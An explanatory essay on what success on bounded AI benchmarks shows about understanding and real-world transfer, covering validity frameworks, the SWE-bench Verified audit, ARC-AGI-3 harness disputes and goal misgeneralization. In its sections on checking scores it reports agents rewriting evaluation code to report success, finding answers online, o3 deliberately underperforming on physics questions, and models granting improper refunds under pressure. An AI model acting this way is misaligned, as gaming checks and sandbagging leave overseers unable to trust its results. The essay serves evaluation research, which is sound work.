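# What success on narrow, bounded AI tasks shows about understanding and transfer to real use

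## What a bounded test is and which claims are built on it

People learn what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do mostly by testing it. An evaluator sets the system some tasks, counts the successes and publishes a score, which others use to choose a product or decide which research to fund. Two cases in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) show how much influence one test result can have. In 1987, the best AI of the day did no better than simple statistics on a speech-recognition test run by a US defence agency, and the result contributed to a funding shortage that lasted years. In 2012, a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on an image-sorting test called ImageNet, and interest surged again.

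A test score measures how a system performed on that test. People usually go further and conclude that the system understands what it is doing, could do other things of the same kind, or would be useful at work. Whether the score supports any of these conclusions depends on other evidence.

Most of these tests use a bounded task, one whose goal, allowed actions, duration and success criterion are fixed in advance, as in a school exam. Many bounded tasks take place in a simulated environment, an artificial setting that stands in for the place where the system would work. The evaluator can reset this environment, and mistakes in it have no real consequences. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) mentions a mock shopping website on which AI systems try to carry out errands collected from real people.

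The idea of a bounded test is close to what the AI pioneer Herbert Simon called a well-structured problem in 1973. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, lists the parts of such a problem as a definite test for a solution, a known space of states from start to finish, and a known set of moves between them. Chess fits this description, but slowing climate change does not, because nobody can list the moves and people disagree about what the problem is. Roitblat objects that humans usually structure the problem before the machine starts, and that solving the structured version may leave the original problem unsolved.

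Evaluators still have good reasons to simplify the tasks they set. Suppose a company wants a robot to fetch crates in its warehouse and, before buying one, builds a simulator of a single hall. The robot must bring the ordered crate to the loading bay within ten minutes, using only its wheels and gripper, without hitting anything. The company can test two rival systems on exactly the same layouts, so the layouts cannot explain a difference in their scores. It can run hundreds of trials in a night, and a short program can score them by checking where the crate ended up. Nobody is hurt if the robot drives into a simulated worker at full speed.

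### Five claims on one score

Suppose the robot's control system succeeds in 470 of 500 runs, or 94%. People may rest any of five claims on that number, roughly in order of strength:

1. It passed these items. It delivered the crate in 470 of these 500 runs.
2. It would pass similar items. On new layouts from the same generator it would succeed about as often.
3. It has the ability, or understands the goal. It can find whatever crate someone orders, and fetching that crate is what it is trying to do.
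4. It would do the same in other settings, such as the real hall or a hall in another city.
5. It is worth using.

The first claim can be false even though it seems only to restate the score. If the scoring program counts a crate as delivered once a corner touches the bay, a system can pass by pushing each crate just far enough to touch it. This is a shortcut, a way of scoring well that uses a feature of the test instead of the ability being tested. The evaluator has to look at the runs themselves to find it.

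The second claim depends on how the layouts were chosen. If the 500 layouts were drawn at random from the generator and the system had not trained on them, the standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 500), about 1.1 percentage points, so the long-run success rate is probably between 92% and 96%. A system that succeeded in 19 of 20 runs would score higher, at 95%, but its true rate could easily be as low as 75%. If an engineer picked the layouts by hand, the formula does not apply.

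More runs don't help establish the third claim. If the ordered crate had a red label in every layout, a system that reads the order and a system that fetches whatever is red would get the same score, whether after 500 runs or five million. To distinguish them, the evaluator has to change the test, for example by putting the red label on a different crate and seeing which one arrives. Roitblat makes the general point that it is a fallacy to reason that a system with the ability would pass the test, this system passed, and therefore it has the ability. Logicians call this affirming the consequent. The inference fails because a method that works only on this test would also pass.

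A puzzle that Roitblat retells shows why the method matters. The task is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjoining squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a checkerboard after two diagonally opposite corners, both red, are removed. A computer can try every arrangement and find that none works. A person can get the same answer at once by noticing that each domino covers one red square and one black, while the board now has 30 red squares and 32 black. Both solvers would get the same score on this board, but on a larger one the computer would have to start its search again, while the person would already know the answer from the same argument.

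The red-label test can still take place inside the simulator, but the fourth claim has to be tested outside it. The real hall has wet floors, torn labels and people walking about, so the evidence must come from runs under those conditions, or at least from runs in which someone has added them one by one.

The fifth claim is about money and time, which the success rate doesn't measure. Suppose each delivery saves a worker two minutes and each failure blocks an aisle for forty minutes. Over a hundred orders, the 94% system saves 188 minutes and wastes 240, so the warehouse would do better without it. A system that succeeds only 70% of the time, but whose failures waste three minutes each, saves a net 50 minutes. Measuring these figures requires a trial with the people who would work with the robot.

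The order is only rough, because a stronger claim can hold where a weaker-looking one fails. If this company puts red labels on every ordered crate, the robot that chases red labels may be well worth buying, regardless of what it understands. A poor score doesn't rule out the later claims either. The simulated robot had no one to ask for help, but in the real hall a worker might move a badly parked pallet in ten seconds, and a system that failed the test only because it lacked that help would do fine.

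### Construct and external validity

Psychologists have faced this problem for as long as they have given intelligence tests, and *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies their vocabulary to AI. Its central term is validity, which means how far evidence and theory support an interpretation of a score. On this view, validity belongs to the inference and only loosely to the test. The paper quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

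Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for school students. Suppose an AI system solves Olympiad problems accurately. One person concludes that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and another that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. The second conclusion goes much further beyond the evidence, because human reasoning also draws on common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and an evaluator can learn little about these from Olympiad answers. Salaudeen and colleagues find the first conclusion reasonable because Olympiad problems often involve linear algebra. But by convention the contest keeps to school mathematics and its problems do not require linear algebra, so even the first conclusion should be checked against some actual textbook questions.

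The framework has three steps. The evaluator first decides whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something that can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a given textbook. A construct is an abstract quality, such as mathematical reasoning or trustworthiness, that a test can measure only through its outward signs. The evaluator then states the claim explicitly, and finally finds or collects evidence and judges whether it supports the claim.

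The evidence needed at the third step depends on how far the claim goes beyond what the test measured. If the claim is only about what was measured, the evaluator mainly has to show that the test items cover the subject (content validity) and that the result holds outside the test conditions. If the claim concerns a different criterion, as with Olympiad problems and textbook questions, someone should also show that the test score predicts performance on that criterion. A claim about a construct needs the most evidence. The parts of the test should match the parts of the construct, and scores should rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same construct, rather than simply following scores on tests of something else, such as memory.

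Two of these ideas matter most for interpreting a bounded test. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure, and the third of the five claims depends on it. External validity, which the fourth claim concerns, is the degree to which a result holds for other tasks, conditions and settings. A test can have one without the other. For example, a simulator might accurately measure a robot's skill at finding crates without showing how the robot copes with a wet floor.

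Salaudeen and colleagues apply the framework to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They find fairly good support for the claim that a system answers such questions accurately, because experts wrote the questions and do better on them than non-experts. The paper that introduced GPQA gives much less support for the claim that a system has a general ability to reason. It reports no correlation with other tests of reasoning and leaves unclear how much of a score reflects reasoning rather than subject knowledge. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers by four of the same researchers from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives a simpler example. Accurate arithmetic is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

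All this is an argument with worked examples. Its proponents call their ratings of the GPQA claims subjective, and they leave later work to test whether evaluators who follow the steps predict real performance any better. They also admit that the argument has a central gap. Judging a construct properly requires knowing how it relates to other constructs and to things one can observe, and nobody has mapped those relations for AI systems.

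The second step, stating the claim, should come before anyone sees the score. Once readers know the score is 94%, they can easily stretch "fetches crates in this simulator" into "handles warehouse work", each choosing the wording that makes the number look best. A claim written down beforehand can fail. It also helps the evaluator see what data to collect while collecting it is still easy. If the company had written "fetches the crate named in the order", somebody would have thought to vary the labels. Salaudeen and colleagues are more lenient. Because the score often already exists and comes from somebody else's test, they let an evaluator work backwards from it to a claim it supports, accepting that this claim will be narrower. That is sensible advice for readers of published results, who often have no other option, but the designer of a new test can and should state the claim first.

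### What the designers of benchmarks report

A benchmark is a standardised test for comparing AI systems. Bean and colleagues studied how often developers of language model benchmarks do this groundwork. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, up to 2024, and cut them to 2,189 with a keyword search. They used a small language model, which they had checked against human judgements on a sample of 50, to narrow these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer recorded what quality the benchmark was meant to measure, what task it used to measure that quality, how the scoring worked and what the paper concluded.

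That way of analyzing a benchmark builds on a 2021 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They criticized benchmarks that the field had come to treat as measures of general ability, and argued that no finite collection of particular tasks can measure it. The 2025 reviewers found that benchmarks still aim to do so. Reasoning was the most common subject, at 18.5% of the benchmarks.

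Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they measured, though 47.8% of those definitions concerned something whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness. In all, 53.4% of the papers gave some evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The last figure is the most surprising because it concerns the second claim, that a system would do about as well on similar items, which is the easiest of the later claims to support.

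Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-life tasks, and 28.5% used only tasks made up for the benchmark. Just under a third of the papers (31.2%) compared their results with a more realistic setting.

These percentages involve a good deal of judgement. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. A benchmark may still be good even if its paper offers no evidence of validity. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, to be generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but they want more clarity when people use the results to make claims about logical reasoning in general.

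They also point out that a benchmark can make a system look worse than it is. About a fifth of the benchmarks (21.1%) require answers in a strict format, and some models have trouble with the format itself. If a model gets the answer right but misplaces a bracket, it scores zero, and someone reading the score table may blame poor reasoning.

### Blocks, chess and the first step

People were reading too much into success on bounded tasks long before language models existed. Around 1970, the most impressive programs for handling English worked in micro-worlds, small artificial domains in which each word had only one meaning. The best known was Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which took typed instructions about coloured blocks on a simulated table, moved the blocks and answered questions about what it had done. It did very well in the blocks world, which tempted people to think that success in larger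 worlds would follow.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus disagreed, drawing on the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's idea of the first-step fallacy. Calling an early success the first step towards a goal assumes that a path leads from one to the other. A person who climbs a hill gets nearer to the sky but will not reach it by climbing further. Ordinary words take their meaning from a situation that speaker and listener share, and dealing with that shared situation was the hard part of the problem. Winograd's program did not have to do this because the design of the blocks world had removed the need.

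Chess is the other standard case. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, in the same speech where he announced machines that could think, learn and create. It took forty years. Roitblat cites Douglas Hofstadter, who argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence, not just calculation. The programs that eventually won did so by searching through a tree of moves and replies, which made them excellent at chess but didn't enable them to do anything else. Hofstadter was wrong about the construct validity of chess, which turned out to measure something much narrower than people had supposed.

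Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a rebuttal to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, in which a section headed "Computers Can't Play Chess" comes just before one headed "Nor Can Dreyfus". Dreyfus also expected the whole AI enterprise to fail, but programs that cope with ordinary English did eventually arrive. They came from training on enormous amounts of text, a method that owes little to the blocks world, so he seems to have been right to doubt the earlier approach but too pessimistic about the goal. His argument shows that a first success doesn't prove an approach will reach the goal, but it can't show that no approach will.

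### When the test is also the use

Sometimes, unlike in the cases so far, nobody wants to use a test result to support a claim about anything beyond the test. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the help of the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing formal proofs. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

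The work had no fixed duration, but the task was otherwise bounded. The rules of logic determined which steps were allowed, and a machine could check whether the success criterion was met. The claim had also been written down in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, about twenty months before the proof.

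Confirming the proof took a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the maintainers of the language and its library certified four things: Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly, Alpöge's code compiles, the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and the proof is valid. To check the proof, they ran several independent programs, two of which have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged all 175,187 modules of the library compiling without an error.

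This result depends only on the first of the five claims, that the system passed one item once. A mathematician who wants to build on the Riemann hypothesis needs it to be true, and the check establishes that whether Claude understood the mathematics, stumbled through it, or did something we don't yet have a word for. The theorem also stays true wherever it is used.

Even so, the first claim takes some care. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives two lines of code that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is a whole number greater than 2. The lines compile, but they let a, b and c all be zero, which satisfies the equation, so the statement is false and can't be proved. The opposite error, a correct proof of something other than the headline result, is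 easy to find. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. One paper announced a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proved Corollary 5.4 instead. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" and looked no further would have assumed that it did.

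The proof does not measure what Claude can do alone, because Alpöge worked on it too, and a single famous success gives no rate of success on other problems. It is much stronger evidence against claims that models could not do such things. In 2025 Roitblat wrote that current models could report insights people had already published but could not solve insight problems that had no known answer. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that models cannot do something, but showing that they can do it in general requires samples and varied conditions.

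How well the test matches the use also depends on the use. Alpöge published no version of the proof in ordinary mathematical prose, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports his estimate that one would run to 60,000 pages. This hardly matters to anyone who wants to know whether the hypothesis is true. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the solution, also requires broad acceptance. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance and added that the prize rules rest on correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. The Lean checkers have dealt with correctness, but the institute means understanding by human mathematicians, and they have barely started reading the proof.

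## Checking that the score was earned

An evaluator has to check how a system got its score before anyone bases a claim on it. The score may be too high because the system passed items without doing the task, as the warehouse robot did when it pushed each crate until one corner touched the loading bay. The same benchmark can also produce scores that are too low, when something unrelated to the ability being tested makes a capable system fail.

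### Passing without doing the task

The simplest way for a model to pass a test is to have seen the answers. Language models learn from text collected from the internet, where many benchmarks and their solutions are also published. Researchers call this overlap contamination, and it can occur without an exact copy. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, which compared models' performance on the problems most and least similar to their training data in two coding benchmarks. The gap was between 32% and 62.5%. Some of it may not come from memorization, since common kinds of problem are probably easier too. The clearest sign of contamination is an answer containing details that nobody could work out from the question.

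A system can also find the answers during the test. This mostly happens with agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from published evaluations. Agents working on security puzzles found the answers, which were secret strings of text, in blog posts. Web-browsing agents opened the benchmark's own dataset on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. Coding agents read the later history of the project they were working on, which can contain the fix they have to write. In each case, the record of the agent's actions shows that it opened these sources.

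Other agents have exploited the grader, which is the program, person or model that decides whether an answer passes. Some rewrote the evaluation code to report success whatever they did. Others used bugs in the scoring or returned a fixed answer that happened to pass. When the grader is an AI model, a system may learn which answers that model rates highly. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing such answers, which may not be what the user wanted.

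A grader can also work perfectly and still reward the wrong thing. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for getting round it. They had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished, and it scored about 20% more than human players on average. The game had counted every point correctly, so checking the arithmetic would have found nothing. The researchers noticed because they watched the boat. (Whether a system trained this way goes on pursuing the wrong goal elsewhere is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

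The last way a system can get a score it didn't earn is through unrecorded help from people. An engineer might restart crashed runs, reword the instructions after a bad batch, or let the system try five times and submit the best attempt. A system that succeeds half the time will succeed at least once in five independent tries 97% of the time, so choosing the best attempt can inflate its score. Whoever picks the good attempt also supplies judgement that the system may lack. The system's own record looks normal even when people have helped in these ways.

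### Failing for reasons outside the test

Kirgis and colleagues list nearly as many ways for a score to be too low. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and supplying a missing tool often raised performance by over 10%. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks from the evaluation group METR, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. In CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the grader underrated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17% because it accepted too narrow a range of numbers.

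Web agents get stuck on pop-ups and on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Some models refuse a task, and the grader counts the refusal as inability. A model can also fail on purpose. In one test, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions, so it should get some wrong.

Time and spending limits are harder to classify. When a time limit cuts runs short, a slightly more efficient agent can score far higher than an equally skilled one. On cybersecurity tasks, performance keeps rising as evaluators allow more computation, by about the same amount with each tenfold increase. Kirgis and colleagues point out that whether such a limit spoils the result depends on the claim. A tight budget hides some of what a model can do in general, but it is part of what is being measured if the claim is about the model's performance on that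 budget.

### The checks, in order

An evaluator can start by testing two agents that have no ability, a do-nothing agent that submits an empty answer to every item and a random agent that chooses its actions by chance. A real system's score should be compared with theirs. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a random agent gets about 25%. In 2025 Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues reported that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-Bench, a customer-service test, because the right response in those tasks was to leave the booking database unchanged. This check takes little effort and finds graders that pass empty work, but it cannot detect memorised answers or a trick that takes skill, such as circling in the lagoon.

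Next, someone should read the transcripts, or logs, which record what the agent received, what it did at each step and how the grader judged the result. Kirgis and colleagues tried this on the same airline tasks, in which a second AI model plays the customer and the agent must look up bookings, make changes and follow a policy document. They ran 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and scored them with pass^5, the chance that five separate attempts at a task all succeed. If an agent succeeded in c out of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is C(c,5)/C(n,5), the share of all possible groups of five attempts in which every attempt succeeded. The score is the average of these estimates over all tasks. An agent that gets each task right 80% of the time scores only about 33%, because 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

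The researchers first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks where the stronger models did relatively worse, which is a good sign that the task is at fault. AI judges then read the logs without seeing the official result and decided whether the agent deserved to pass, and the researchers checked each question by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the reference answer conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow; in eight, the instructions were ambiguous; and in eight, the database or the grading was wrong. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

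The flawed half of the tasks is the same size as the other half, so agents must have scored about 1.6% on it to average 20.8% overall. Dropping tasks that agents fail will always raise the average, so the correction depends on the manual check being right. That check has some support, because Cuadron and colleagues had already found many of the same faults in 2025, and Kirgis and colleagues learned this only after finishing their own analysis.

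In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer keeps pushing for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but the logs showed that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

People who read logs this way can also fool themselves, so Kirgis and colleagues suggest that evaluators decide beforehand what the reading is meant to establish, make sure the logs contain everything the agent saw, compare any automatic labels with human ones on a set-aside group of cases, and count how often the behaviour occurs in passed and in failed runs. The last count matters because cheating does not inflate the score if the run fails anyway.

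When the tested task is itself the intended use, as with a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an agent that succeeds by an unforeseen route has still shown ability. Usually, though, the evaluator wants to know whether the agent would still succeed under different conditions, and an agent that copied a fix from the project's history will have nothing to copy when the bug is new. Reading logs won't always reveal how an agent succeeded, because a model that answers from memory may leave a transcript that looks like honest work, and companies often hide part of a model's reasoning.

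The best check for memorisation is to test the model on new items, either written by the evaluator or drawn from material that appeared after the model's training ended. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, and 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. A drop like this doesn't prove memorisation, because the new flaws may also be harder. To separate the two explanations, the evaluator needs people, or a model trained before either set existed, to attempt both. Evaluators can also keep items secret. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers of the ARC puzzle contests report top scores only on unpublished tasks. New items still give unreliable scores if the grader is broken.

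Evaluators audit the grader by giving it answers whose quality they already know. It should accept correct answers that take an unusual route and reject wrong ones that look right. Evaluators need to test both kinds because a grader can be too strict on one item and too lenient on the next. An audit finds only the faults that evaluators think to look for, and it doesn't show how the system produced its answer.

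The evaluator should vary the harness, which is the software around the model during the test, including the prompts, tools, memory, and limits on time and spending. If the same model scores very differently in two reasonable harnesses, each score measures the model and harness together, and should be reported with the names of both. The comparison can't show which harness is right, because that depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

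The record of human interventions has to start before the first run and should include every restart, hint, prompt change and discarded attempt, along with who made it and why. It will contain only what people notice and report, and it can miss earlier help, such as an engineer's weeks of tuning the harness on very similar tasks.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

For about eighteen months, SWE-bench Verified was the standard measure of how well AI systems write software. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model received the report and the code from before the fix, and had to write a change. Two sets of hidden tests graded the change. One set, which failed on the old code, checked that the problem was fixed, and the other checked that everything else still worked.

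Some of those tests rejected good answers, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each. In August 2024 it released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. On 23 February 2026 the company stopped using the benchmark, for reasons it gave in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. It took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and required a detail missing from the problem description. For example, a solution to one problem from pylint, a code-checking tool, could pass only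 if it contained a function named `get_annotation`, because the tests imported it by that name. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things the description hadn't requested. One of these problems came from a code change that fixed three separate issues, but the model received the description of only one. The other 5.1% had other serious flaws.

Those percentages come to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A capable system that had never seen the solutions could therefore have scored at most about 84% without lucky guesses, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble with, so it could find correct answers that the tests rejected but was poorly suited to finding wrong answers that the tests accepted.

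OpenAI's other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the reviewers considered almost impossible. One, from the Django project, required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the report never explicitly asked for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter was added around Django 4.1, which it could have learned from the release notes.

The company then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the official solution and 15 turns to vary its approach. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and another judge checked the strongest cases to see whether GPT-5 had given the answer away. All three models could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact new pattern for checking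 usernames, with line numbers, from little more than the problem's identifier. These examples show that each model had seen some of the material, but not how many points it gained from that.

The two faults made each other worse. If a test demands a name that the report doesn't mention, a model can hardly pass without guessing or remembering it. OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, now marks its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

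OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. No model in its probe had been able to recite a complete solution from it. Ganhotra recounts that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026, after auditing the benchmark's public part and estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best score on that part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By that estimate, sound tasks could have supplied at most about 70 of the 80.3 points, so at least about ten came from tasks that OpenAI considered broken. Ganhotra wants benchmark publishers to release such audits with the scores, and criticizes OpenAI for publishing its overall finding but not its verdict on each task.

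### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of harness

In November 2026 one model got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain that a system receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of allowed actions at each step. It has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions.

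The score compares the number of actions a system uses on each level with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public played the games, and that the baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than the baseline. Zeng and colleagues report that the best verified score for a frontier model at launch in March was 0.51%.

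By July the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The low score puzzled the company because the model had already helped settle open problems in mathematics and had beaten commercial video games. After reading some of its attempts, OpenAI staff reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that ARC Prize's standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model therefore had to work the game out again each turn from a list of past moves and its own short notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

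OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of cutting old material to make room, had the system summarise it, a method called compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the system produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

ARC Prize now runs models both ways. Its Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its maker built. The table gives results for the unpublished games, except for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose results come from OpenAI's own test on the public games. The September figures for GPT-6 Astra are from ARC Prize. The last three rows come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

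| Model | Standard harness | Harness with the maker's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. On the standard harness, the only condition in which both models have a score, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, 11 points ahead of Astra. Comparing that 81.2% with Astra's 100%, which was achieved outside the standard harness, would put the two models in the wrong order.

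ARC Prize says that the two harnesses measure different things. The standard one shows how models compare when each gets the same minimal interface and has to choose which notes to keep. The foundation believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should succeed under those conditions. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The adapter shows how well a model does with the equipment it normally has. Someone choosing a model to use through OpenAI's own products will learn more from the adapter score.

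The case for allowing a tailored harness is strong here. OpenAI trains and sells its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so the standard harness removes reasoning the model would have in real use. The human testers could remember their thinking from the previous move. The adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 for GPT-6 Astra's best run compared with about $26,000 for its best run on the standard harness. Across six settings for how long the model reasons, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. This suggests that much of the model's effort on the standard harness went into recovering what it had already worked out.

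ARC Prize replied to OpenAI in July that using one setup without company-specific features keeps comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. A shared setup may still suit some models better than others. Part of the dispute was about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features available for Claude. The standard harness has also changed over time. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* mentions a new default prompt that invites models to carry notes forward and clarifies that only the last action they mention counts.

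A harsher criticism appeared when OpenAI announced the earlier model. The opening summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave the 99.9% score but left out the 62.7%, and the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributed the result to the software. The headline overstates the software's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two kinds of help in July, retained reasoning and compaction, and reached only 38.3% on games that were easier for it than the unpublished ones. Most of the difference between that score and 99.9% must come from GPT-6 Astra itself.

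Other harnesses contribute more of the solution. Zeng and colleagues' harness makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan inside it. With this harness and no change to the model itself, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. That is an impressive result for a model given a good method, but the people who supplied the method could play those same games beforehand. Zeng and colleagues also reran any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for a freely available model that ran on a single graphics processor, and attributes the score to many design choices combined.

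A tailored harness therefore seems fair when it restores what the model has in ordinary use, contains nothing specific to the test, and is fixed before anyone sees the results. If it also supplies a strategy, the score reflects both the model and the strategy. ARC Prize takes this view of its runs with PRO-LONG, a harness that let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own code, because the human testers had no such tools. The adapter also makes it harder to check how the model solved a game. ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapter carries from one move to the next, whereas on the standard harness the model can keep information only by writing it in notes that people can read.

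## Testing which goal the system is pursuing

Even when a result passes all of these checks, it may not show which goal the system was pursuing. The warehouse robot that chases red labels has not exploited a bug in the grader or memorised answers, but once the labels move, it will drive just as skilfully to the wrong crate. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that had previously coincided with the intended one.

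When a developer rewards a system for reaching an intended goal, another goal, the proxy goal, may earn the same reward in the training situations. Training adjusts the system only according to reward, so it gives neither goal an advantage through the reward. Which one the system learns depends on chance and on what that kind of system learns most easily. The difference stays hidden until the system meets a case where the two goals call for different actions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general proof that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce a system that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

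The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, where the developer sets a goal that is a poor substitute for the intended one. The boat in CoastRunners is an example of misspecification, because it scored very well under a badly chosen rule. A system that misgeneralizes its goal scores badly even though the developer chose the right rule.

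### Coins, keys and coloured spheres

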